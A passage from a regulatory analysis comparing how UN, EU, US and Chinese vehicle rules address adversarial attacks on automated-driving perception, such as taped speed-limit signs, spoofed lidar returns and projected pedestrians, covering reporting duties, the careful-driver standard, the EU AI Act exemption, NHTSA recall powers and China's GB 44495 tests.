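The proposed wording is broader because it requires only that someone identify a threat, but the threat must still be to a control unit. As with No. 155 itself, that is easiest to argue for false lidar returns and hardest for the taped sign. If a laboratory published a working attack on a particular lidar, the change might also require the manufacturer to report it before anyone used the attack on the road.

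The reporting rules also have a gap for cars that stop in unsafe places. Annex 3's reportable occurrences include failing to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a safe stop, when one is necessary. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International pointed out that this item doesn't require a report if the car reaches that condition in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way. Suppose false lidar returns convince a car that it can't continue, and it stops in a motorway lane. If nobody hits it, the stop may not be reportable under this item, even though the attack succeeded.

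The guidance is not final. In September 2026, GRVA asked for a revised version to go to WP.29 informally in November, with possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guidance is meant to explain the regulations without adding obligations, so it could support a broad reading of the reporting duty but couldn't create a separate duty to report deceived sensors.

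### Does the "competent and careful" driver help?

A competent and careful driver would usually read a taped 35 mph sign correctly, and would doubt an 85 mph limit on an ordinary street even if the sign were convincing. A car that accelerates to 85 does worse than that driver. So does a car that reacts to false lidar returns on an empty road, since a person would see no obstacle and drive on. Both cars fail the standard, and no one has to decide whether the cause was a cyber-attack.

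The standard is less helpful with the projected pedestrian. A careful person driving at night might brake for the projection too, so the manufacturer could fairly argue that its car did what a good driver would have done. The standard also doesn't reward abilities that people lack, such as using radar to check whether the figure is solid.

How much the standard helps depends on whether a manufacturer has to match the driver in every situation or only on average. With $p(c)$ again the frequency of condition $c$, let $r_A(c)$ and $r_H(c)$ be the expected harm in that condition from the automated system and from the human driver. The average comparison requires

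$$\sum_c p(c)\,r_A(c) \leq \sum_c p(c)\,r_H(c).$$

A stricter comparison would require $r_A(c) \leq r_H(c)$ for every reasonably foreseeable $c$.

Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one serious crash per million kilometres and an automated system has 0.2 in ordinary traffic. The system also meets an altered sign once every ten million kilometres and crashes half the time, which adds 0.05 crashes per million kilometres, for a total of 0.25. The system passes the average comparison because it is still four times as safe as the human drivers overall. It fails the stricter one because hardly any careful person would crash at half of the altered signs.

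The draft guidance leaves this choice largely to the manufacturer. Paragraph 3.2.3(b) describes the driver as a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator, and manufacturers are asked to explain how they apply it. They may compare the system with a reference driver or define the behaviour expected of it, and neither approach is presumed better. In a paper of 31 May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed naming both approaches, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Crash statistics for a population of drivers suit a comparison with the average driver. A list of expected behaviours would cover reading a partly altered sign correctly only if someone included it.

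Annex 3 of Regulation No. 157, as reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, describes a careful driver in numbers as part of its guidance on critical traffic disturbances. In one of its models, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g over 0.6 seconds. At 60 km/h, this driver would stop in about 42 metres. The model is useful for deciding whether a car could have avoided a vehicle that cut in front of it. But it assumes that the driver has correctly perceived the danger, so a manufacturer that used only this model would learn nothing about how its system handles altered signs.

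Consumer Reports told NHTSA that the comparison with a human driver is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. In its December 2024 survey of American adults, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to other vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test would make the human standard much easier to enforce, but a car could pass it with ordinary objects and still be fooled by an object designed to deceive it.

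The informal group on automated driving has requested a mandate to keep amending both texts. It foresees at least two rounds of changes, with final drafts due by GRVA's January 2029 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The amendments could require systems to match the careful driver in each foreseeable situation, and name altered signs as an example. Such a requirement would fit the existing structure and wouldn't depend on how No. 155 defines a cyber-attack.

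## Does the EU AI Act impose a robustness duty on vehicles?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not directly impose a robustness duty on car manufacturers. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be robust and secure, including against adversarial examples, which are inputs made to fool them, but the Act exempts vehicles from this article. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain vehicle rules. Manufacturers will have to meet the Article 15 requirement only if the Commission carries it into vehicle law.

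### What Article 15 requires

Under paragraph 4, a high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Under paragraph 5, it must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples.

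This wording avoids most of the difficulties with ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155. It covers an attack that changes the perception software's output, even if the attacker never enters the vehicle's electronics. Tape placed on a speed-limit sign to fool cars is plainly an input designed to cause a mistake, and so are false lidar returns computed to look like an obstacle. The projected pedestrian is less certain, since the network has arguably made no mistake. But the projection still alters how the system performs, and paragraph 4 covers inconsistencies in the environment whether or not anyone intended them.

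Article 15 is much vaguer about how much resistance is enough. It requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks but, like No. 155, sets no pass mark. A manufacturer could probably comply by checking signs against a map and limiting sudden jumps in the set speed, even if the network remained easy to fool. But the manufacturer could hardly leave adversarial examples out of its analysis, which No. 155 arguably allows.

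### How the Act exempts vehicles

Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, and that product needs an independent assessment before sale. Type approval is an independent assessment, so the classification of a car's AI system depends on whether it is a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain how to decide this. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, reports that they give lane assistance as an example of a safety component. The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

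A cruise control that adopts the speed limit it reads from a sign is a harder case, because the manufacturer could call it a convenience. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or automation, but not those whose failure would endanger health and safety. A cruise control that can accelerate to 85 mph on a 35 mph road would be hard to exclude.

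The Act applies directly to high-risk AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems, including aviation and railways. Section B includes the two main EU laws on vehicle approval: Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which sets up the type-approval system, and Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, which sets general safety requirements. For high-risk systems related to Section B products, Article 2(2) provides that "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply". This excludes Article 15 and the penalties in Article 99.

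In place of a direct duty, Articles 107 and 109 of the AI Act amend two vehicle regulations. Article 107 adds a paragraph to Article 5 of Regulation 2018/858, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 107*, a page on the Commission's information site. Under that paragraph, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15) "shall be taken into account" in delegated acts concerning AI systems that are safety components. Delegated acts are rules the Commission makes to supplement or amend a law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 109* gives almost the same wording for Article 11 of Regulation 2019/2144, but for implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law.

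These duties fall on the Commission, and only when it uses those powers. The power in Regulation 2018/858 lets it update the list of rules a vehicle must meet for approval, and the one in Regulation 2019/2144 lets it make rules on automated vehicles. The detailed rules for several driver-assistance functions come under other powers. One of these functions is intelligent speed assistance, which the EU requires in new cars and which determines the speed limit from a camera, a map or both. The Commission could apparently rewrite the technical rules for speed assistance without having to consider Article 15, even though putting tape on a speed-limit sign is an obvious way to fool the system.

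"Taken into account" is also a weak instruction. The Commission must consider robustness, but it could probably conclude that vehicle rules already deal with it well enough. The wording for machinery is much stronger. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 15 will not apply to it directly either, but the Commission must adopt delegated acts in which the Act's requirements "are reflected", with a consistent level of protection.

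| Product | How Article 15 reaches it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Toys, lifts, medical devices | Applies directly to high-risk AI | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | The Commission must adopt acts that reflect it | Acts must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, buses, lorries | The Commission must take it into account when it uses certain powers | None |

### What changed in 2026

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in products until August 2028, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay matters little to car manufacturers because they are exempt from those requirements. More important for vehicles, the Omnibus made Articles 107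 and 109 of the AI Act apply as soon as it entered into force.

The Commission had used both of the relevant powers a few months earlier, in March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) set technical rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself without a driver. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) added valet parking and the driver assistance systems covered by UN Regulation No. 171 to the list of approval rules for mass-produced vehicles. The recitals, which explain the reasons for each act, do not mention the AI Act, which the Commission was not yet obliged to consider.

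In July, the European Parliament and Council wrote in Recital 27 of the Omnibus that Section B laws, which include vehicle law, will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. This wording is stronger than "taken into account", but a recital is not binding, and the Omnibus sets no date for vehicles.

The Omnibus also added Article 60a, under which a member state may let manufacturers of Section B products test them in real-world conditions against Articles 8 to 15. A manufacturer could therefore choose to test whether its car meets Article 15 without having to comply with it. The member state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the manufacturer must agree a testing plan with the relevant authority. The member state must also ensure that the bodies running public infrastructure cooperate, which would help a manufacturer that wanted to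 test its car with altered signs on a real road.

### What manufacturers owe in the meantime

Vehicle manufacturers' main cybersecurity duties in the EU come from UN Regulation No. 155. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that EU law incorporates UN Regulations either as requirements for type approval or as alternatives to EU rules. Regulation 2019/2144 makes No. 155 a requirement, so the uncertainty about whether it covers deceived sensors also applies in EU law.

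Car manufacturers are subject to neither the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act nor those of the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), the EU's general law on the security of products with digital elements. Article 2(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products to which Regulation 2019/2144 applies, since these already have their own cybersecurity rules. For products covered by both Acts, a high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

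*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets more specific rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area or along a predefined route, such as robotaxis and shuttle buses, as well as valet parking. These vehicles must detect and respond appropriately to relevant objects and events, such as pedestrians, obstacles, traffic signs and road markings. They must also handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios.

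The definitions help an assessor who wants to include perception attacks. Critical scenarios include unexpected conditions with an "exceptionally low probability of occurrence", so a manufacturer can't dismiss altered signs just because they are rare. The manufacturer could still argue that a particular pattern of tape was not foreseeable. Like No. 157, the regulation requires the manufacturer to consider "operational safety", including hazards from infrastructure and from foreseeable misuse or errors by other road users.

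The definition of unreasonable risk is less helpful because it compares the *overall* risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The average comparison that a manufacturer might choose under UN Regulation No. 185 has the same weakness. The acceptance criteria also draw on accident data where available, which are as poor a guide to tampering here as in SOTIF.

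The cybersecurity clause in Regulation 2022/1426 requires protection from "unauthorised access" in accordance with No. 155. It is narrower than the one in No. 157, which requires that cyber-attacks not impair the system. Altered signs and projected images involve no unauthorised access, and false lidar returns involve it only in a loose sense. The duties on detection and operational safety are therefore a better basis for requiring protection against perception attacks, although they don't mention deliberate deception.

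A successful attack might not appear in the records that the regulation requires. The vehicle must record events such as collisions, failures and the start of emergency operation. Braking hard for a false obstacle will probably create a record, but misreading a sign and driving too fast without hitting anything is not one of the listed events.

The Commission's valet-parking rules of March 2026 come closer to a duty to protect what the vehicle perceives. Under these rules, the availability, compatibility and security of any outside information the system relies on "shall be ensured". Some systems find their position from markers fixed in the car park, which an attacker could move or cover. An authority could reasonably apply the clause to such markers, although a manufacturer might argue that "information" means data transmitted to the vehicle. The clause applies only to valet parking, which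 has a maximum speed of 30 km/h.

### Double certification or a missing duty

Supporters of the exemption can argue that it avoids double certification. An authority already examines every vehicle type before sale, and if a second body assessed the same camera under the AI Act, the two could reach different conclusions. Vehicle rules can also be more precise than Article 15, with specific scenarios and test conditions. Many of these rules come from the UN, so an additional EU duty could mean extra checks for cars that other countries have already approved.

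The risk of double certification is smaller than it may appear, because the AI Act makes its requirements for Section A products part of the assessment they already undergo. Something similar might work for vehicles, but integration would be harder because type-approval authorities follow different procedures from the private bodies that assess most Section A products.

Critics can object that, because of the exemption, the EU's most explicit rule on adversarial examples has no effect for cars. Recital 37 of the Omnibus supports this objection. According to the recital, the requirements for high-risk systems address risks inherent to AI, including poor robustness and vulnerability to attacks by third parties, and complement the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them". If that is true of vehicle law, exempting cars removes protection that vehicle law does not provide.

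The supporters have the better argument about who should assess vehicles, since leaving this to type-approval authorities avoids double certification. But that doesn't justify excluding adversarial robustness from the assessment, and the critics are more convincing on what the rules should require. The EU's treatment of machinery shows that it can keep a sector's own procedure and still set a deadline for carrying over the requirements. Until it does the same for vehicles, a manufacturer that ignores adversarial examples risks questions from an approval authority and claims under the Product Liability Directive, but not a penalty under Article 15.

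### The next vehicle rules

Articles 107 and 109 will have their first test when the Commission next uses the powers they cover. One likely occasion is the mass production of robotaxis. The small-series scheme limits each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. In the March 2026 rules, the Commission described valet parking as the first step in lifting that limit. Lifting it for robotaxis would probably require new technical rules under Regulation 2019/2144, and Article 109 would then oblige the Commission to consider Article 15.

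In June 2026 the Commission proposed that the EU vote for UN Regulation No. 185. If the Commission later adds No. 185 to the list of approval rules, as it did with No. 171, Article 107 will apply. The Commission can't change a UN Regulation by itself, but it could propose amendments at WP.29 or add a requirement in EU law.

The Commission may find suitable wording in the work of WP.29's informal group on AI. The group's draft reference document of June 2026 lists "adversarial input manipulation" among the risks of using AI in vehicles, and France asked to keep that entry, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Germany and Japan proposed adding recommended requirements, such as defining test criteria and thresholds. The American manufacturers' association AAPC wanted neutral, factual statements that would not pre-empt regulation, and the United States marked some passages as outside the group's mandate.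 The document will not be binding, but if the entry stays in, the Commission could cite it as a reason to include adversarial examples in the next vehicle rules.

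## What does United States federal policy require?

No binding federal safety standard covers vehicle cybersecurity or attacks on perception systems. Voluntary federal guidance recommends that manufacturers consider altered road signs, lidar spoofing and errors induced in machine-learning models, and it is more explicit about these threats than UN Regulation No. 155 or EU vehicle law. If a car on sale proves easy to fool, NHTSA would have to rely mainly on its authority over safety defects, which it has not yet used for this problem.

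### What manufacturers certify

Manufacturers certify their own cars against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). By statute, each standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and be stated in objective terms. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) adds that the test procedures must enable a manufacturer to ensure that its vehicle complies. Most standards therefore specify something measurable, such as a stopping distance. A manufacturer must recall a car that fails a standard, and must also recall a car that has a safety defect even if it meets every standard.

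No federal standard requires a car to read speed-limit signs, so a car that reads 35 as 85 doesn't violate one. The most relevant standard is No. 127, on automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in 2024. It requires cars to brake for vehicles and pedestrians, and includes two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. A projected image of a pedestrian would be a natural third test. But according to *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a review by the law firm Sidley, NHTSA plans to revise the standard's test requirements as a "deregulatory" measure, so a harder test seems unlikely.

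NHTSA is also adapting older standards to vehicles without manual controls. In June 2026 it proposed removing the requirement that such vehicles have a hand or foot brake control. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, quotes the agency as calling it "an independent question" whether the vehicle brakes appropriately in a given situation. A driverless car that stops abruptly for a projected image could therefore still meet the brake standard.

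One binding federal rule concerns vehicle cybersecurity. In January 2025, the Department of Commerce banned automated driving software with certain links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban restricts who may supply the software but doesn't require it to withstand spoofed signals.

### The 2022 cybersecurity guidance

NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), which replaced a 2016 edition, describes manipulation of sensor data as "an emerging area of cybersecurity". Under Recommendation G.6, manufacturers "should consider" the risks from GPS spoofing, road sign modification, lidar and radar jamming and spoofing, camera blinding, and "excitation of machine learning false positives".

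Recommendation G.6 explicitly covers altered signs and false lidar returns, and a footnote cites McAfee's test. A projected pedestrian falls under false positives, because the network detects a person who isn't there. ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 leave open whether this kind of deception is a safety problem or a security problem. G.6 largely answers that question for the United States, because a security engineer who follows the guidance has to consider tape on a sign rather than leave it to the safety team.

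A manufacturer could "consider" altered signs without acting on them, for example by deciding that they are too rare to matter. NHTSA goes further in Recommendation G.7, under which manufacturers should remove any unreasonable risk to safety-critical systems or reduce it to an acceptable level, and where possible eliminate functions whose risk is both unavoidable and unnecessary. For a cruise control that follows any speed sign it reads, that could mean asking the driver to confirm a large speed increase. NHTSA also wants vehicles to respond safely "even when an attack is successful".

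The guidance sets no pass mark, and manufacturers don't have to send NHTSA any evidence that they followed it. The agency appears not to have updated it since September 2022. In March 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, announced new guidance on automated vehicle safety. Covington reports that the agency had not disclosed the new guidance's subject, though staff expected to consult on remote assistance and on how vehicles interact with emergency responders.

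### The AV Framework and the missing performance standard

The Department of Transportation and NHTSA announced their AV Framework in April 2025. Its stated principles are to prioritize the safety of automated vehicles already on public roads, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment. Most of the resulting proposals adjust standards written for human drivers, such as those on windscreen wipers and gear displays. This continues an older pattern, as NHTSA acknowledged in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) that its notices had focused more on vehicle design than on how the automated driving system performs.

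The previous administration proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in January 2025. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* set out how companies would apply, take part and report publicly, with independent assessment of their safety processes. An assessor could have asked about sensor deception, as under type approval. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. According to Covington, the agency noted that industry comments suggested that participation would be minimal, while safety advocates thought a voluntary programme wouldn't be comprehensive enough.

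NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving systems (ADS). The July agenda lists this work at the "pre-rule" stage, before any proposal. NHTSA expects to identify the driving skills that need assessment and to develop objective, repeatable tests for them. The agenda entry, as Sidley quotes it, doesn't mention deliberate attacks. Morrison expects the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration, according to Aletihad (2026), but Sidley doubts they will be ready by then.

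Exemptions already give NHTSA a way to review some vehicles before deployment. In summer 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox, whose robotaxi has no manual controls, from parts of eight standards so that it could operate commercially. According to Aletihad, Zoox must report inappropriate stops on the road as well as crashes, and the agency can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems. A stop caused by false lidar returns might therefore appear in Zoox's reports even without a crash. NHTSA can also change an exempted vehicle's operating conditions over time, so it could require evidence about sensor deception without writing a new standard. This power doesn't apply to a robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals and meets every existing standard.

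The United States voted in June 2026 for GTR No. 26, which would bind American manufacturers only after an NHTSA rulemaking. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* predicts that the country "almost certainly" won't adopt the text into domestic regulation. Its qualitative duties are hard to turn into the objective requirements of a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. The GTR may still influence what American regulators consider credible evidence.

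### Would a crash report reveal an altered sign?

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) or level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025 to concentrate on crashes likely to need follow-up. Between then and the end of the year, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADS and 787 involving level 2 systems. By July 2026, its follow-up under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency is drafting a rule to make the reporting permanent.

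The duty to report depends on whether the system was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash and on how serious the crash was. The cause doesn't matter, so a company would have to report a serious crash that followed a misread sign. But the order doesn't cover cruise control that manages speed without steering, because that is level 1. If McAfee's testers had not braked and the car had crashed with only that function engaged, the order might not have applied. The order also doesn't cover attacks that cause no crash.

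The report might not show the cause. The public data include the posted speed limit, the car's speed before the crash and a short narrative, but no field for tampering. A report of a car travelling at 80 mph where the limit is 35 should prompt questions. But if the company takes the limit from the car's own log, and the car recorded it as 85, nothing in the report will look wrong. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative from the public as confidential.

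False lidar returns would be harder still to recognise. The log would record the car braking for an obstacle, and only a comparison with camera footage might show that the road was empty. Even then, an ordinary software error would be the more likely explanation. NHTSA can demand more data from the company, but it needs some reason to suspect an attack.

### Could NHTSA order a recall?

NHTSA can act without a standard on perception. Federal law defines defects to include those in a vehicle's performance, and requires a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and may follow it with a deeper engineering analysis. Most manufacturers agree to a recall before the agency orders one. If a manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after giving it a hearing, and may then have to defend the order in court.

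NHTSA's 2016 enforcement guidance confirms that these powers cover software and automated driving. Software that creates an unreasonable safety risk is a defect, and if the agency knows the engineering cause, it can act before failures occur on the road. The April 2016 draft of the guidance listed five factors for judging a cybersecurity vulnerability: the time since its discovery, the expertise an attacker needs, how much is publicly known about the system, the window of opportunity, and the equipment needed.

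These factors closely resemble the attack-potential scale in ISO/SAE 21434, on which copying a published sign attack rates as highly feasible. If such an attack works on cars still in use, all five factors therefore support finding a defect, though the case is weaker for lidar spoofing.

An attack demonstrated only by researchers can lead to a recall. In 2015, after two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, although it maintained that it had found no defect. Unlike altering a sign with tape, that attack involved breaking into the car's electronics.

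Other cases relate more closely to perception. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with its Full Self-Driving Beta software. One of NHTSA's concerns was that the software might not respond adequately to changes in posted speed limits. In October 2024, the agency began investigating how Tesla's software performs in sun glare, fog and dust, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In May 2026, it opened a preliminary evaluation of Avride, whose automated cars had crashed in Texas. Covington quotes NHTSA as saying that the crashes involved the system's "competence", for example in responding to stationary objects partly blocking the lane.

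None of these cases involved an attacker, but they show that NHTSA treats poor perception and poor driving decisions as possible defects even when every component works. A manufacturer facing a recall over altered signs would probably argue that whoever altered them was at fault. The leading court decision, *United States v. General Motors* (1975), gives that argument only limited support. The case concerned truck wheels that broke, often after owners had overloaded the trucks. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures, including those from foreseeable abuse by its owner. A stranger who alters a sign isn't the owner, but the reasoning about foreseeability still applies fairly well, and NHTSA has told manufacturers in guidance since 2022 to consider road sign modification.

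The requirement for a significant number of failures is a bigger obstacle. NHTSA would have few if any real crashes to cite, so it would have to rely on the known cause and the severity of the possible harm. For driver assistance, the manufacturer would also argue that the driver can brake. NHTSA would also need to show that the car is unreasonably easy to fool, since any camera can probably be fooled by some altered sign. A car that accelerates by 50 mph because of one strip of tape, without checking the sign against a map, would be a good test case, and a better one if it were driverless.

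NHTSA could probably obtain a recall of vehicles that can be deceived, but only if the attack is cheap, repeatable and dangerous. It does not appear to have tried, and McAfee's 2020 report does not seem to have led to a recall. NHTSA can use its defect power on only one model at a time, and only after sale, so it can't use that power to make manufacturers test for deception in advance.

### The bills in Congress

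Two House bills would require safety cases. The U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in February, would forbid the sale of a vehicle with an ADS unless the manufacturer had developed a safety case. In it, the manufacturer would have to show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and explain how the ADS detects relevant objects and events and obeys traffic law. NHTSA could obtain the safety case on request but wouldn't have to approve it before sale.

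The bill would also require a cybersecurity plan covering reasonably foreseeable risks from "cyber attacks or unauthorized intrusions, including false and malicious vehicle control commands". This is narrower than NHTSA's voluntary guidance. Tape on a sign involves no intrusion, and the command to accelerate comes from the manufacturer's own software, so only a broad reading of "cyber attack" would cover it. The bill's duties on detection and traffic law fit better, because a manufacturer that had to explain how its car obeys speed limits would almost certainly have to explain how it reads signs. It could do so, however, without mentioning that someone might alter them.

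The BUILD America 250 Act would cover commercial vehicles such as lorries and buses. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It would require only a study of cybersecurity. It would also bar the department and recipients of federal funds from buying lidar from "countries of concern". Like the Commerce ban, this restriction is based on where a sensor comes from and does not address how easily a laser can fool it.

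The SELF DRIVE Act advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February, with its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrawing her support and voting against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Its backers hoped to attach it to the next general transport law, but in the summer Congress extended the existing law until 11 December 2026 instead of replacing it (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). The replacement was still under negotiation in mid-September.

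California already has a binding clause much like the one in the SELF DRIVE Act. Its 2018 rules for the public deployment of automated vehicles required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles met current industry standards for defending against, detecting and responding to cyber-attacks, unauthorized intrusions and false control commands. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can refuse or suspend a permit, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 after a crash. But the clause refers to industry standards, so a company could follow ISO/SAE 21434, rate altered signs as a low risk and still certify that it complies. The SELF DRIVE Act would limit states' power to regulate automated vehicles, which could leave the federal clause as the only one.

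### Guidance or a binding rule?

Guidance is easier to keep current than an FMVSS. A test that specified particular patterns of tape could be out of date before it took effect, and manufacturers could train their networks on those patterns without making the networks harder to fool in general. NHTSA similarly found that fixed conditions on exemptions "cannot account for the dynamic nature of ADS technologies". A binding rule also faces a political obstacle because a 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulation.

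The first argument for a binding rule is that nobody outside a company can tell whether it has followed recommendation G.6. NHTSA's guidance has mentioned altered signs for four years, but the agency has no general duty to check what manufacturers did about them. NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP partly because it expected few companies to take part, which is another reason not to rely on voluntary measures. In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't regulate, recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for level 2 systems. It had investigated two fatal crashes in which drivers relied too heavily on such systems. That finding weakens the argument that the driver is enough of a safeguard against a misread sign.

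The objection to fixed tests is good, but it doesn't apply to a duty to analyse the risk and keep the evidence. The SELF DRIVE Act already contains such a duty for cyber risks. Congress could extend it to perception attacks by adding the list from recommendation G.6 to the cybersecurity plan. NHTSA could then ask to see the analysis before a crash prompted an investigation.

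## What do China's mandatory standards require?

China has binding standards on vehicle cybersecurity and automated driving, whereas the United States relies largely on voluntary guidance. The Chinese cybersecurity standard requires manufacturers to assess and address risks in general, which can include attacks on perception systems. But the tests it prescribes cover connections, software and data, so a car could pass them all and still brake in response to false lidar returns.

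### How the standards bind manufacturers

Chinese law forbids producing, selling or importing products that don't meet mandatory (GB) standards. Recommended (GB/T) standards are voluntary, but *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial English guide, explains that they can become binding when a regulation, permit or contract relies on them. GB/Z documents contain technical guidance.

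The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) enforces the vehicle standards mainly by deciding which models enter its catalogue. It can also suspend or withdraw a listing if production cars don't conform. The national standards subcommittee for connected vehicles described these powers in its drafting note to the consultation draft of the cybersecurity standard, *《汽车整车信息安全技术要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2022).

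Recommended standards may soon become mandatory. The cybersecurity standard began as a recommended standard in 2019, and the authorities made it a mandatory project in 2021. In July 2027, a mandatory standard on automated driving systems will replace the recommended one issued in September 2024. MIIT is consulting on the same change for vehicle data.

### GB 44495 and UN Regulation No. 155

The cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, dates from 23 August 2024 and was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026. An amendment of 28 January 2026 limited it to passenger and goods vehicles, which excluded trailers, and applied it to new vehicle types submitted for approval on or after 1 July 2026. For types already approved, the 2022 draft proposed applying the standard from the 25th month after it took effect, which would be January 2028 counting from the original date.

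The drafters based the Chinese standard closely on UN Regulation No. 155. According to the subcommittee, the chapter on the cyber security management system follows paragraph 7.2 of the UN text, the chapter on basic requirements follows paragraph 7.3, and the technical requirements draw on Annex 5. But China has no duty to recognise UN approvals, so a manufacturer with a No. 155 certificate still has to meet the Chinese standard.

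The basic requirements are the most likely to cover perception attacks. In a commercial English translation, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024) defines vehicle cybersecurity to include protecting the vehicle's functions. Clause 6.3 requires the manufacturer to identify the vehicle's key elements and to assess and manage the risks, taking account of interactions with external systems. Key elements include those that contribute to "vehicle security", which probably means safety, since Chinese has one word for both. If so, a camera used for automatic braking would qualify.

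Like paragraph 7.3.4 of No. 155, clause 6.4 requires other measures if the listed ones (those in chapter 7) aren't sufficient for a risk the manufacturer has identified. The manufacturer must explain why its measures are reasonable and test whether they work.

The Chinese standard has no list of threats like Annex 5, because its drafters turned the annex into a list of measures. An assessor is therefore less likely to treat a list of threats as complete, but the risk assessment depends even more on which threats the manufacturer's own analysts think of.

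### The prescribed tests

Chapter 7 covers external connections, communications, software updates and data, and chapter 8 describes how to test the requirements. Four of the tests show the approach:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| No serious flaw in externally connected systems left untreated six months after official publication | Scan for flaws and compare the results with the official database |
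| No unnecessary network ports open | Scan the ports and compare them with the manufacturer's list |
| Remote commands must be authentic | Send forged commands and see whether the car obeys |
| Remote commands must be authorised | Send commands that exceed the user's permissions |

Another laboratory can repeat these tests and should get the same result. In the first half of 2022, six test organisations worked with 12 manufacturers to try out the draft's tests. Of the 80 methods, they accepted 54, found that 17 needed changes, and left nine untried. Seven of the nine concerned direct communication with other vehicles or roadside equipment (V2X), which none of the cars had.

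No published test method in chapter 8 involves an altered sign, a projected image or a laser, and the clauses that come closest to sensors fit these attacks poorly:

- **Physical interfaces.** Clause 7.1.4 requires access control on directly accessible interfaces such as USB and diagnostic ports. Anyone can reach a camera's field of view, but a camera can't demand a password from the light that enters it.
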